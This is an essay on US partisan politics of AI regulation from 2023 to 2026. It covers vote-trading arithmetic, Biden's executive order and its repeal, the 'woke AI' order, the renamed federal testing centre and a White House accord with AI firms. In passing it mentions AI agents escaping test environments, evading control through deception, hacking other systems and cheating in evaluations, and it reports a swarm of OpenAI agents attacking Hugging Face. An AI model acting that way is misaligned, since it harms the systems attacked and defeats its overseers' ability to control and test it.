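Concentrated power explains the hiring audit less well. An employer might buy simple ranking software from a small vendor unconnected to any frontier laboratory. Limits on OpenAI's computing power would not change the ratio between men's and women's interview rates at that employer. The narrow camp can therefore agree that concentrated power is dangerous and still deny that it explains most discrimination.

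Two people who blame the same companies may also want opposite remedies. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Senator Hawley attacked AI executives in September 2026 for backing measures that he said would exempt them from antitrust law and let them collaborate. People who fear a race between laboratories might welcome such an exemption, because rivals could then agree to slow down. People who see concentrated power as the underlying problem would oppose it, as Hawley did.

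The potential allies also disagree about how AI should develop. The geoengineering writer wants to slow or stop research on the most general systems. The civil rights letter's signers say good rules would build public trust and so help ensure the technology's "sustained use and acceptance". The two sides could campaign together for an incident-reporting law, but probably not for a pause.

One critic also objected that members of a large coalition may keep quiet about conclusions their allies find strange. The writer agreed that this is probably a real drawback, but replied that allies also bring knowledge no single group has. Bristow and colleagues suggest ways to cooperate that require less agreement. An institution can assign separate concerns to separate teams, and researchers can act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they think the other side is right. They believe these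 validators make rival groups easier to understand. That is a good reason for the two communities to stay in contact, even if they lobby for different bills.

### How extra provisions can win votes

"No one lives a single issue life," Leadership Conference president Maya Wiley said in the group's *AI Roadmap Reflects a Step Toward Bipartisanship* (2024). The strategic argument starts from a similar observation, that few people will lobby a senator about losing control of AI but many worry about a job, a loan or a child. After the 2026 midterms, Senator Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that people feared for their work, their privacy, their children's mental wellbeing and democracy. Sanders also wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, and could hope to interest people who have those worries in a ban.

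A coalition of this kind has begun to form. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is an open letter about discrimination, surveillance at work and economic insecurity. Its signers include unions, civil rights groups and groups that campaign on AI safety, such as Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter had set off the quarrel with ethics researchers only three years earlier.

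Money for workers draws support from other groups. When Senator Kelly turned part of his plan into a bill in September 2026, the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers praised it, as did the civil rights leader Al Sharpton (Senator Kelly's office, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026).

The equivalent in Congress is vote trading. Suppose again that a chamber has 100 members and that a bill needs 60 votes. A narrow bill on frontier models has 55, from 25 Democrats and 30 Republicans. Many other Democrats think it requires too little of the companies. Its sponsors add a clause that makes developers liable for damage and another that protects children from harmful chatbots. They gain 15 Democrats and lose 5 Republicans. The bill now passes with 65 votes, from 40 Democrats and 25 Republicans.

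In the notation used earlier, *S* is 55, *G* is 15 and *L* is 5. With 15 new votes, the sponsors could have lost up to 10 Republicans and still reached 60.

The enlarged bill has the same support that the narrow bill had in the earlier example, before the addition of a fairness duty defeated it. If adding that duty had the same effect here, sponsors would lose a bill they had saved by broadening it earlier. They have to count votes separately for each provision, because "broad" and "narrow" are too coarse to predict the result.

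Supporters of a narrow agenda can question whether the 15 Democrats would really have withheld their votes, since legislators have a reason to exaggerate their doubts while sponsors are offering concessions. If all 15 would have voted for the narrow bill in the end, it would have had 70 votes, and the sponsors lost 5 Republican votes without gaining any Democratic ones.

Democrats sometimes block a popular bill that they consider weak. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* describes a vote held weeks before the midterms on who should pay for the power lines and plants that data centres need. The House had passed the bill by 417 to 3. In the Senate it got 57 of the 60 votes it needed, because all but four Democrats opposed it. They objected that it only required state regulators to consider making companies pay. The vote is imperfect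 evidence, since both parties were campaigning and the Democrats wanted a stricter bill rather than one that covered more harms. But it suggests that a modest bill can fail for lack of Democratic votes as well as Republican ones.

Hawley shows how a Republican might join a broader coalition for his own reasons. MeriTalk reported that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but that he wanted companies to pay when an AI agent they had recklessly designed shut down a bank or crashed a hospital's emergency room. A safety advocate worried about losing control of AI systems could support the same liability rule.

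A more damaging reply to the strategic argument is that the groups that signed the workers' letter, which accuses the Trump administration of serving "tech oligarchs", mostly have influence with Democrats. Many Democrats in the new Senate would support a reasonable safety bill anyway. The sponsors will have more trouble finding Republicans and getting the president's signature. According to Roll Call, the White House was unlikely to approve of an earlier liability bill that Hawley had backed. Unions could help with a few Republicans, and public pressure with more, but a long list of supporters from one side is weak evidence that either would.

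### Which additions attract Republicans

Of the proposed additions, protecting children has the best record. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. Several families had lost a child to suicide. The best-known response in Congress is the GUARD Act, which Senator Hawley introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions (chatbots that imitate a friend or partner) for minors and require companies to check users' ages and chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Companies would also face criminal penalties if their chatbots drew minors into sexual conversations or urged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office.

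The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* lists four Republicans (Katie Britt, Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee) and eight Democrats (Richard Blumenthal, Catherine Cortez Masto, Ruben Gallego, Maggie Hassan, Mark Kelly, Chris Murphy, Mark Warner and Peter Welch) as Hawley's cosponsors.

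Sponsors of other Senate bills on AI in the same Congress give a rough comparison.

| Bill | Subject | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Chatbots and children | 5 | 8 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Company reports on jobs lost to AI | 1 | 2 |
| AI LEAD Act | Liability for harm from AI products | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing of advanced AI | 1 | 1 |
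| AI Civil Rights Act | Discrimination by algorithms | 0 | 5 |

All the bills except the one on civil rights have sponsors from both parties. But Hawley is the only Republican behind the bills on jobs, liability and testing, so their bipartisan sponsorship reflects little more than one senator's unusual views. Only the GUARD Act has a group of Republicans behind it. Bipartisan work on child protection also goes beyond Hawley. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reported that John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced another chatbot bill in June 2026.

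The testing bill is evidence against any simple rule that AI safety bills should not combine safety risks with social harms. Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to look for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and the use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries. According to Roll Call, they also include serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Hawley evidently did not object to including social harms in a safety bill, although race is not named among them.

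Sponsors of the AI Civil Rights Act present their bill very differently. An earlier version would have banned algorithms that discriminate in opportunities, goods or services, and required tests before use and every year afterwards. Those rules would protect applicants of any race. Yet the Fox News headline said the bill aimed to "especially" protect "Black, Brown and marginalized people" (Hall 2025, *Rep Pressley pushes AI Civil Rights Act*). Both parties compete to be seen as protecting children, but racial equity is much more clearly a Democratic issue. Petrocik's idea of issue ownership would lead us to expect the contrast in the table. Sponsorship is a crude measure, however, because Edward Markey and the bill's other four sponsors are all well to the left and may not have looked hard for Republican partners.

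Sympathy for children does not guarantee a law either. The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Its lead sponsors are Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who also defended state child-safety laws against the moratorium. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* describes how Rand Paul, a Republican, blocked an attempt to pass the bill in the Senate without a vote, arguing that platforms would restrict lawful speech. The House had already passed a weaker package, which Republicans supported 162 to 32 and Democrats 104 to 85.

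Child protection also divides the broad coalition. The ACLU, which wants stronger rules against discrimination, opposes both online safety bills on free-speech grounds. Markey voted for the Senate version in committee but worries that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people. A sponsor who adds a children's clause to win over Republicans may have to reassure some of the people who first asked for a broader bill.

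### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also took part in the Senate talks of 2026. In March she had told AI & Tech Brief, in *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), that a federal standard should be "respectful of people's work" as well as protect national security. In October she expanded the idea into six principles, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), a law firm's guide for health insurers, explains several of them in more detail.

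1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for systems that could cause a catastrophe. They would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI agents that escape a test environment. Open-source models would have specialised standards.
2. Government and independent experts would test models continually, and audit firms would examine developers much as accountants examine a company's books. Developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards.
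3. Developers would disclose serious risks in plain language, report incidents promptly and face liability for foreseeable harm. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection.
4. Government and industry would develop AI tools that find and repair security flaws.
5. The law would protect children, and AI companies would help pay for apprenticeships and training. Where AI influences decisions about jobs, health care or credit, it would have to be transparent, fair and under human oversight, and people could ask a qualified person to review the result.
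6. The United States would work with allies on common standards. Cantwell also proposed an emergency line to China, which she compared in MeriTalk to the red phone of the Soviet era.

Almost all the social policy is in the fifth principle. The pre-release audit applies to catastrophic risks, so a hiring tool would not need one merely because it ranks applicants. Cantwell's demand for fairness and human review is also less specific than the civil rights groups' demand for bias audits and disparate impact liability. Her main example is a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. A retired Republican whose insurer refuses an operation has as much reason as anyone else to want human review. Crowell & Moring believes the priorities appeal to both parties. But senators can like a set of principles without accepting any duty that follows from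 it, as with the 2024 roadmap.

The narrow camp's natural response is to pass the other five principles and leave the fifth for later. Some Democrats already work this way. In July 2026 the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of a frontier AI bill built around catastrophic risk (Representative Trahan's office, 2026). She plainly doesn't think every AI bill has to deal with every harm.

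The reaction of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives some idea of how much support a shorter framework might win on the right. Its analysts liked the defensive tools, American leadership abroad, and the reliance on NIST, whose standards are usually voluntary. Three of their five main objections concern the fifth principle: rules on harmful content for young people may violate the Constitution, companies already pay for training without a mandate, and a duty to make "consequential decisions" fair could restrict speech, as they believe Colorado's law does.

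Cutting the fifth principle would remove those three objections, but the other two would remain. Cato fears that mandatory audits would become a licensing system for AI, like the approval process for new drugs. It also wants a federal law to override state laws, which Cantwell's framework does not address. Both objections would apply equally to a bill that dealt only with weapons and loss of control.

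## The conservative objection to AI safety as social policy

Many conservatives believe that officials and companies already use the word "safety" to decide political questions on which voters disagree. They see this, rather than the number of harms a bill covers, as the real problem. A rule against harmful output can determine what a chatbot tells people about sex and gender. A rule about representation can determine who appears in a picture of a doctor or a soldier, and a bias audit can push an employer towards equal results for groups whose members may not be equally qualified. People who hold this view can still take biological weapons seriously, but they object to putting weapons tests and social policy in one programme, because anyone who opposes the social policy then seems to oppose safety.

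The hiring audit gives conservatives a reasonable example. An employer whose software sends 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women to interview could reach the four-fifths threshold by interviewing six more women or eight fewer men, though interviewing fewer men would help nobody. The ratio doesn't show whether the software ranked anyone wrongly. An employer afraid of a lawsuit might adjust the results by sex, and many conservatives would call that discrimination. Supporters of audits reply that a low ratio only starts an inquiry, and that the employer can defend the software by showing that it picks better workers. The two sides disagree about whether unequal results alone should oblige an employer to explain itself to the government.

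### What Biden's order asked for

Republicans directed the objection at Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles, including security, competition, support for workers, civil rights and privacy.

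The firmest demands in Biden's executive order concerned security. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Until officials wrote a better technical definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to describe their training plans, protection against theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had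 to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

The order's civil rights provisions called for guidance and reports but imposed few duties on companies. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring with AI. The order directed the housing department to explain how existing law applied to tenant-screening software, and the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. It "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias. None of these provisions required AI developers to audit a model for fairness before releasing it, so the order is weak evidence that Biden forced a social programme on AI companies.

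Other passages of the order fit the objection better. It wanted workers to have a say over AI "including through collective bargaining", which a conservative could fairly call Democratic labour policy. It also connected bias to the security tests, because its definition of red-teaming gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as the first example of a flaw. At first, companies had to report tests for dangers such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves. Once NIST had written testing guidelines, they would have to report results under those instead. NIST could in principle have included tests for discrimination, which would have required companies to send the government results on how their models treated race and sex. The order did not require this, but a suspicious reader could see how reporting on security risks might expand to cover speech.

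The charge of censorship has less support in the text. Biden wanted labels on AI-generated content, and he told agencies to guard against the misuse of personal data, including its chilling effect on First Amendment rights.

Some critics cared more about how Biden made the policy than about what it contained. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have made AI law "by executive decree". That criticism applies to the security duties as much as to the civil rights guidance. Biden had avoided having to find 60 votes in the Senate, but the next president could undo his work just as easily.

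### From campaign pledge to repeal

Donald Trump pledged within weeks to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech, speaking at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 (Lovelace 2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 adopted the promise to cancel the order, which it said "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. In its place, the platform offered AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (quoted in Fortune 2024). The platform combined a complaint about regulation with a complaint about ideology, and a party that objected only to the regulation would still have repealed the order.

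The best-known example of the second complaint came from Google's chatbot Gemini in February 2024. Users who asked for pictures of historical figures got images of Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers, among other errors. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

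The episode supports part of the objection. A company that wanted to treat groups fairly had built a product that misrepresented history, and most users had no way of knowing what instructions had caused the errors. But Google made that choice itself, and Biden's order did not call for it. Trump had also made the Republican promise two months earlier, so the episode can't explain it, though it made the promise much easier to defend.

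Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed his own order. Fortune (2025) noted that it repeated the platform's phrase about human flourishing and was in line with Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI". Eric Gastfriend, who led the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the order a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy, and said that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's policies.

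The new order required three White House advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, not just their work on civil rights (Federal Register 2025). The revocation had removed the legal basis for both the security reports and the guidance on hiring. If Republicans had objected only to the social policy, Trump could have revoked the civil rights section and kept the rest. Repealing the whole order suggests that opposition to regulation mattered at least as much, or that the administration no longer trusted anything associated with Biden's order.

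Vice President JD Vance made the administration's case at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He argued that governments, businesses and non-profits had used AI to advance unpopular social agendas, and cited image generators that showed George Washington as Black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised to keep American AI free from ideological bias and to prevent its use for censorship. Vance acknowledged that some safety concerns remained, but wanted governments to focus on the benefits.

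### The "woke AI" order and the instructions to NIST

Trump turned the complaint about ideology into policy on 23 July 2025, when he signed an order on the AI models the government buys. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

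Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model, which he didn't name but which resembles Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The order applies only to federal contracts and says the government should hesitate to regulate what private customers use. A supplier can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing any ideological judgments, for instance by publishing the model's standing instructions. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. A supplier that breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem would have to pay for removing its model. The order thus places a lighter burden on private companies than a mandatory bias audit would, though a firm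 that wants federal business may prefer to build one model for all its customers.

On the same day, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations for agencies. One was for NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Because the guide is voluntary, companies could still test for discrimination after the deletion, but they would have less official help in deciding how and less reason to expect credit from a regulator for doing it.

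The plan also called for deregulation, and proposed directing federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws took this approach further. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) pointed out that the United States had little red tape to remove compared with the European Union and, in some respects, even China.

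### The reply that this is also a social agenda

Critics answer that Trump replaced one set of social judgments with another, since removing discrimination from a guide to risk also means deciding which harms count. Built In's *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Is Here, And It’s About What You’d Expect* called the deletions "paradoxical" in a plan that promised free speech and opposed "social engineering agendas".

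It is hard for an AI developer to have no policy on how its model represents social groups. Suppose someone asks an image generator for 100 pictures of nurses in a country where 90% of nurses are women. The model's training images exaggerate this pattern, so it draws 97 women. The developer can leave the result alone, correct it to 90, or aim for 50. Leaving it alone requires the least intervention but is inaccurate. Aiming for 50 may express an ideal of equality but is even less accurate. Correcting it to 90 seems truthful, but it requires the developer to measure and adjust group representation, which many critics of DEI dislike.

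The conservative objection is much stronger when a model depicts George Washington than when it depicts an imaginary nurse. Historians know what Washington looked like, so a developer that changes his race has made an error. For the nurse, the developer has to choose whether the model should reproduce its training data, match the real world, or treat groups equally, and the principle of neutrality doesn't settle which.

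The wording of the woke AI order adds to the critics' case. Its second principle forbids partisan judgments of every kind, but DEI is the only dogma it names, and the order counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Social scientists study both. A model that accurately summarised evidence of unequal treatment could satisfy the first principle, truth-seeking, and still leave a cautious supplier worried about breaching the second.

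Defenders of the order can reply that a customer is entitled to specify what it buys, and that disclosure gives suppliers an easy way to comply. That is a good defence of the purchasing rules, but a weaker one of the changes to the NIST guide, because the government writes the guide for everyone and proposed to remove one side's concerns from it.

Republicans can broaden an AI safety agenda too. A weapons-testing bill with a clause on ideological neutrality might lose Democratic votes for much the same reason that adding a hiring audit would lose Republican ones. A sponsor who wants a narrow bill would have to leave out both.

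### What the federal AI institute kept

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023, and the institute did much of the testing work that Biden's order called for. The institute survived the order's repeal, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, made the objection in one sentence, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used for too long "under the guise of national security". Lutnick gave no example of censorship by the institute.

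The tasks listed beneath that sentence are less dramatic. CAISI would work with companies on voluntary standards, sign voluntary testing agreements with them, and lead evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the body's primary role was "more or less the same".

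The center's name changed a second time, from CAISI to CAISSI, after a September 2026 order told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump told reporters that "the other word is a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

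| Matter | Biden's order, 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biological risks | Guidance and benchmarks for tests | Evaluations, with chemical weapons named as well | Same as 2025 |
| Systems that evade human control | Part of the definition of a dual-use model | Not named | Not named |
| Discriminatory output | Part of the definition of red-teaming | Not named | Not named |
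| Companies' part | Compulsory reports to the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Work abroad | Shared safety principles, even with competitors | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign rules; study of rivals' systems | Same as 2025 |

Discrimination disappeared from the list, as the narrow camp would expect, and tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons stayed. But people worried about catastrophe also lost two things that matter to them: companies' duty to report and the explicit mention of loss of human control. The phrase "demonstrable risks" may explain why loss of control was omitted, since officials can more easily show that a model finds software flaws than that a future one might escape control. The words "such as" left CAISI free to study other dangers, and its later research included work on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

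Observers disagreed about what the first renaming meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the survival of the institute's core mission as a sign that both parties supported it. Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. CAISI's presentation to NIST's advisers in March 2026 gives Carvao some support. It listed five focus areas: the spread of AI through the American economy, a favourable environment for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026). Only secure deployment comes close to what most people mean by AI safety. The tests had survived, as MacKenzie said, but by then the centre described them as part of a programme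 to help American AI win.

The government also kept using the word "bias". In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of a consortium of about 280 organisations that advised it on AI measurement. The new name reflected a change of focus that had begun in the Action Plan, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. One of the consortium's six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security. Another has "Bias Effects" in its title and works on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can use language models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. The administration had asked NIST to remove references to misinformation from a guide for the public, but it still wanted to protect its own analysts from misinformation. Some technical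 work on biased or false output can evidently continue if its sponsors describe it as reliability work.

### Why testing expanded in 2026

For its first year, the renamed centre suited a government that had little interest in regulating AI. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company held it back from general release. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. According to NIST, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new secretary's directions and the Action Plan. An AFP report in Expansión, *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026), identified Mythos as the apparent trigger for the change of policy and cited American reports that the National Security Agency was testing the model.

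In June, Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this order, too, as an apparent reaction to cybersecurity risks. It was Trump's first set of AI safety rules and came more than a year after he cancelled Biden's, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026).

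CAISI's history is consistent with the narrow strategy, but it does not test whether security work survives once fairness is gone. Trump had removed the fairness provisions by the summer of 2025, and little new work replaced them for most of a year. Testing expanded when one model, Mythos, alarmed national security officials. Dropping fairness may have made it easier for a Republican administration to respond, because officials could extend CAISI's work without seeming to revive Biden's programme. But no comparable Republican administration kept the fairness tasks, so nobody can say whether it would have refused to test Mythos.

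AI testing also gained influence inside the government, though its place there was unsettled. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

### The "hoax" and the Accord

In September 2026 Trump rejected a warning about AI that contained no fairness agenda. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower development in an essay published on 12 September. He wrote about loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and cited the July attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted international cooperation and outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said that they shared his concerns. The warning closely matched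 what the narrow camp recommends, and it was voiced by technology executives rather than civil rights campaigners.

Trump first answered mildly, telling reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that" before complaining of "negative forces" (WVIA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX" and compared the people who wanted guardrails to those who had warned about climate change, according to the AP report in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the safety debate in starkly personal terms.

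Trump's reasons were competition with China, a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and the folly of business leaders who ask for rules that could bankrupt them. None of these depends on race, sex or speech. The comparison with climate change suggests he had begun to treat catastrophic risk itself as one of his opponents' causes, an outcome the narrow strategy is supposed to prevent.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, gave a more considered answer. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He also doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge liability claims. WVIA quoted him as supporting their decision "to be responsible". Sacks accepted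 that a model might be dangerous but saw no need for new rules, because he expected companies to protect themselves from lawsuits. Removing a hiring audit from a bill would not answer this objection. A sponsor would have to show why one company cannot safely slow down while its rivals carry on, or why liability after a catastrophe comes too late.

Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

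1. Internal controls would monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. They would also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team would check that those controls work and fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of them.

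Fairness, children and jobs do not appear among the four layers. The layers do cover loss of control in a practical form, since a model that breaks into systems without instructions is close to what Amodei had warned about. Trump had agreed to precautions against a danger he had just called a hoax, so his words are a poor guide to what his administration will accept. They still matter as a party cue, because Republican voters and legislators are more likely to hear about the "hoax" than about a board committee.

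The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows that turning the measures into law may one day make sense. On 4 October he also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials, who have 120 days to report. Their remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*.

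In July 2023, Biden obtained voluntary promises from AI companies on internal and external security testing, information sharing, and ways to detect AI-generated content. After the 2024 election, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted in FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* that Trump would give less priority to safety, and that work on ethics and bias would not be "top of mind". She was right about bias, but the result on safety is more mixed. The Accord specifies in greater detail who must check a company's controls, but it is less demanding than Biden's Order 14110, which required developers to send their test results to the Commerce Department. Under the Accord, reporting goes no further than the company's own board.

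On 3 December administration officials met the signatories and set dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The Accord gives the government no penalty to impose on a company that misses a date. Only Congress could add a lasting one, and Republican senators would have to decide how to vote when the president has both signed the Accord and called the danger a hoax.

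## The case that breadth is not what divides the parties

Amodei's warning of September 2026 contained no fairness agenda, but Trump still called the danger a hoax. That is hard to explain if Republicans object mainly to social policy. The division has at least three other possible explanations. Republicans may distrust regulation of any kind, legislators may follow a president from their own party, or AI companies may spend money to stop rules they dislike.

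These explanations can all be partly true, and we can rarely tell them apart from one vote. Suppose sponsors add the hiring audit to a bill on weapons tests. The bill now includes a cause associated with Democrats, but it also imposes a cost on employers and gives a federal agency more power. A Republican who votes no may object to any of these. To find out which, we would have to change one feature of the bill at a time.

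| Explanation | What should change Republican votes | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the agenda | Removing fairness provisions | Making the remaining duties voluntary |
| Size of government | Making duties voluntary or lighter | Removing fairness provisions that impose no duties |
| Loyalty to the president | A new president, or a change of mind by the current one | Rewriting the bill |
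| Industry money | A change in what companies oppose | Removing provisions that companies don't mind |

### Republicans and the size of government

Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) describes the Republican approach under Trump as "laissez-faire", with occasional squabbles over details. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told AP that legislatures tend to "cover things up with red tape and hyper regulation". Hindustan Times reported that he also thought AI companies should police themselves. Johnson's objection would apply to a bill that required a weapons test, even if the bill said nothing about discrimination.

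The Trump administration's record is close to a test of this explanation. Trump accepted CAISI's voluntary evaluations and the September Accord, both of which deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But his administration has opposed binding safety mandates, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* notes, even though a law that made testing compulsory would deal with much the same harms. A dislike of compulsion can therefore explain the difference, while breadth cannot.

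Other decisions fit a general preference for small government less well. The administration wanted NIST to delete diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to AI risk. No company has to follow the guide, so the objection was to the subject. Republicans also accept some strict rules, such as the GUARD Act's criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots harm children. In September John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, planned to propose a "kill switch" measure that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. A preference for small government doesn't explain why Republicans make these exceptions and not others.

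### Loyalty to the president

Legislators who contradict a president from their own party risk losing influence or facing a primary challenger. The opposing party gains when the president's policy fails, so its members have a reason to resist it. If these incentives divide the parties, they should switch positions when the other party wins the presidency, even on an identical bill.

AP found in September that Johnson had largely deferred to the White House on AI. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who helps lead the congressional AI caucus, thought there was already enough support to pass several bills, including one with a kill switch. "It's very much a leadership issue," he said. If Beyer was right, persuading Trump or Johnson would have done more to get the bills passed than any revision to them.

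Some Republicans did break with the president. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). Michigan is a swing state, where loyalty to Trump may have been less valuable than in most places.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that the parties barely fought over AI from 2017 to 2022, under a Republican president and then a Democratic one. Control of the White House seems to matter only once a president has taken a prominent position. And after Trump adopted testing, Democrats in 2026 asked for more instead of turning against it. Loyalty therefore explains how Republican leaders acted better than it explains how Democrats did, and polls taken under different presidents can show whether it explains voters' views.

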